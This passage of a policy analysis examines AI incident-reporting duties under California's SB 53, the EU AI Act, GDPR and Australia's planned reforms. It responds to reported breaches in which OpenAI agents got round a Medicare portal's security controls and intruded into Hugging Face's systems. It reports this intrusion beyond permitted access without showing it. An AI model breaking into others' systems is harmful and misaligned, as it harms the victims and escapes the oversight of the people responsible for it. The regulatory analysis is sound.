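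SB 53's provision on deceiving the developer fits the breach poorly, because the controls the agent evaded belonged to the Medicare portal rather than to OpenAI. Even if it had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to a California office by 27 August, and that office would have had no duty to pass the report on to the Australian government.

The Australian rules have a different gap, which concerns who must report an intrusion. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes a 72-hour duty to disclose an intrusion, and suggests that the government may create a similar duty for AI companies whose products cause one. Lawmakers wrote ordinary breach laws with criminal intruders in mind, who will never report themselves, so they put the duty on the victim. When the intruder is an AI agent, its owner may be a respectable company that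 knows exactly what happened while the victim knows nothing.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with this reading of the law. They told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that they could currently choose whether to notify and would welcome a duty to report, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

It is less certain whether OpenAI broke any other Australian law. HeadTopics states flatly that the agent broke none, but the same article says the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australian government sources thought a violation unlikely, according to a report by the broadcaster ABC summarised in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

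If the 72-hour rule from earlier examples had required OpenAI to report to Australia within 72 hours of documenting the breach, Canberra would have known by 15 August, 26 days sooner. It still would not have known for 57 days, because a reporting deadline runs from discovery. If OpenAI had owed the report only to an American authority, Australia would have depended on that authority to warn it. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped a third country. A useful standard therefore needs to require companies to monitor their models as well as report breaches, and each country to name an office that reads the messages it receives.

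### What Australia plans to do

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review he had ordered after the breach. He said they include mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. He also announced an AI regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

The recommendations themselves are more tentative. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review recommends that officials "consider" time-bound reporting but sets no rule or start date. On the five-step scale, Australia has so far reached a promise of a statute.

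But the proposals would fill much of the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), from an anonymous site that quotes the official text, adds that the government will explore ways to encourage reports of near misses. Officials will also consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take "reasonable steps" to prevent its model's harmful conduct. This duty resembles the due diligence that international law expects of states, but it would apply directly to companies. It has the same weakness, because courts would have to decide what is reasonable before the industry has settled practices to compare.

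Australia is a market-friendly democracy and an American ally, so its adoption of a reporting duty would be weak evidence that states with opposed foundations can converge. But the Australian case does show how quickly one embarrassing incident can change a government's priorities.

### Hugging Face noticed first

The July breach at Hugging Face took almost the opposite course. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI then established that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. OpenAI disclosed its models' role only days after Hugging Face reported the breach.

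Here too, the developer seems to have had no legal duty to report. The local news site Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency services office told a hearing in California on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. This is one official's judgment rather than a court's, but his office receives the reports. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

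Hugging Face may have had its own duty to report the breach. Under the EU's GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data, and Hugging Face has many European users. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken any customer data. Such a duty would have required Hugging Face to say what it had lost, but it would not have required OpenAI to say whose models had carried out the intrusion, which is what a safety regulator most needs to know.

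The two incidents suggest that notification currently depends on the victim's defences. Hugging Face, a technology company, was monitoring its servers, while Services Australia was running what Information Age calls a dated legacy system and heard about the breach from the company that caused it. Poorer countries' defences are likely to be more like Services Australia's than Hugging Face's, so these countries have the most to gain from a duty on developers to notify victims.

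### The same duty with very different penalties

Two laws can require the same report but penalize a company very differently for not filing it. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the state attorney general has to sue to recover it, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

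Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion fails to report one incident, and there is a 10% chance that officials discover this and impose the maximum fine.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1.5 billion | $1 million |
| Expected fine at a 10% chance | $150 million | $100,000 |

The maximum fine in the EU is 1,500 times as large as in California. If disclosing the incident would cost the company $5 million in lost contracts, it should still disclose in the EU even if staying silent carried only a 0.4% chance of the maximum fine. In California, staying silent would be cheaper even if the company were certain to pay the maximum fine.

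The comparison exaggerates the difference in practice. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to impose anything near the maximum for one late report. A Californian prosecutor might find several violations in one incident, and companies also risk private lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Still, no plausible adjustment would close a 1,500-fold gap. The maximum administrative fine under South Korea's AI law is lower than California's, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

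California's penalties also apply to fewer companies than its requirements do. Every frontier developer must report critical incidents, but the fines in SB 53 apply only to large ones. A start-up that used investors' money to train a model above the compute threshold, while earning less than $500 million a year, would have to report incidents but could not be fined under the law for failing to.

Larger fines can discourage reporting if a company expects to be punished for the incident as well as for concealing it. Suppose a regulator would fine a developer $10 million for a breach and has a 10% chance of discovering a concealed one. A developer that reports the breach pays $10 million, while one that conceals it has a 10% chance of paying $10 million plus the fine for concealment. Reporting is cheaper on average only if the fine for concealment is more than $90 million, which is possible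 in the EU but far above California's cap.

HeadTopics reports that Australia is instead expected to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. If the fine in the example fell to $1 million for a developer that reported in time, any additional fine for silence would make reporting cheaper. But developers would then have less reason to prevent the breach. Regulators could reduce that problem by withholding protection from companies that repeat the same failure.

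The size of the penalty for breaching a shared standard matters nearly as much as the wording of the duty. Negotiators usually leave penalties to national law, because legal systems differ in how they punish companies. They could at least agree on a minimum penalty, set as a share of turnover, which would have a similar effect on companies of any size.

### Models that a company uses only itself

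Both incidents began with models that OpenAI was running internally. The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, according to Information Age. As the comparison of domestic laws showed, the European and Chinese laws mostly apply only after some form of release. The Council of Europe's convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

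Even California's regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use would not have revealed the Medicare breach in time. If OpenAI sent one in July for the second quarter of 2026, it could not have reported the breach, because the company had not found it yet.

OpenAI itself has proposed the most specific remedy. In August 2026 it asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had earlier opposed SB 53, the state law it now wants strengthened, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

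This definition fits the two incidents much better than SB 53's because it does not require deaths or a billion dollars of damage. It also describes an event that officials in Beijing or Brussels could recognise without agreeing on anything else. But the proposal has at least two gaps. An agent doing research for the company's own staff may be in neither training nor evaluation, and a duty to monitor does not by itself require the company to tell the victim.

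It also relies on the developer to watch itself. OpenAI eventually found the Medicare breach by reviewing its own records, and a less diligent company might not have looked. Embedded evaluators, which OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to accept, would provide a check, but they too could miss one run among billions.

### Open-weight models after release

A duty to report incidents has little effect on a developer that has published a model's weights, because the developer no longer controls the model and may not know how others use it. If someone in another country uses a copy to break into a hospital's network, the developer may not find out until the attack is reported in the news.

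The best available remedy is to test the model before publication, when the developer can still withhold the weights. The Czech trade magazine Computertrends reports that Australia's rules will require evaluation of open models (*Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). Reuters' account of the announcement does not mention this, so the claim needs confirmation.

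Evaluators who test a model before publication have to anticipate everything other people will later do to it. They can retrain a copy to see how easily its safeguards come off, but they cannot try methods that nobody has invented yet. If they wrongly judge the model safe, the regulator can order the developer to take down its own copy but will have no practical way to recover the others. Moreover, a government can impose the test only on developers it has some power over, even though models published by other developers soon become available everywhere.

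Legislators could instead put duties on whoever modifies the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who retrained it for a day on 100 chips, at the chip speed assumed in the earlier example on inspections, would use about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly a hundredth of 1% of the original. That might be enough to remove safeguards, but it would be far below the Commission's limit. A lower limit would cover more people who weaken a model's safeguards, but also thousands of researchers and small companies who adapt models harmlessly.

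### Companies and computers in other countries

A company can also respond to a strict law by moving or by training its models in another country's data centres. Governments worry about this even when no company has threatened to leave. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* suggests that the threat of prison for executives could discourage AI companies from building data centres in Australia. This is speculation, and Australia also has some leverage because companies need its approval to build. TimesLIVE reported in September that large data centres in which OpenAI and Anthropic were partners were still waiting for government clearance.

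The usual remedy is to base a company's duties on where it does business instead of where it is located. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, proposes requiring companies to follow Australian rules if they want to operate in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. The EU AI Act already applies to developers outside the EU that offer their models inside it, so a company gains little by moving from San Francisco to Singapore if it still wants European customers.

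Market access gives Australia leverage over OpenAI, which has customers there and wants more. It would give Australia no leverage over a laboratory without Australian customers, even though that laboratory's agent could reach an Australian portal just as easily. Australia could make the intrusion a crime wherever it began, but to punish the company it would need access to the company's assets or executives, or another government's help. Small countries also have less leverage, since an American developer might not notice if one of them banned its unsafe model.

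Foreign data centres raise a separate question about which government should act. Suppose an American company runs an agent on servers in the United Arab Emirates, and the agent damages a network in Brazil. Due diligence might oblige the Emirates to act because the servers are on their territory. It might also oblige the United States to act because it can regulate the parent company. Each could say the other was better placed to prevent the harm. The Emirates can inspect the building but may not know what the company was training. American officials can demand the company's records but cannot enter the building without permission.

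A shared standard could settle this in advance by requiring the parent company to report to its home government on all its models, wherever they run, and requiring the host government to give inspectors access. The home government could not then claim ignorance. But this works only if both states have joined, and a company that wants to avoid it can look for a host that has not. The United States could discourage that by attaching safety conditions to its export licences for advanced chips. Its November 2026 rule would be poorly suited to this because it exempts companies headquartered in the United States, which train most frontier models.
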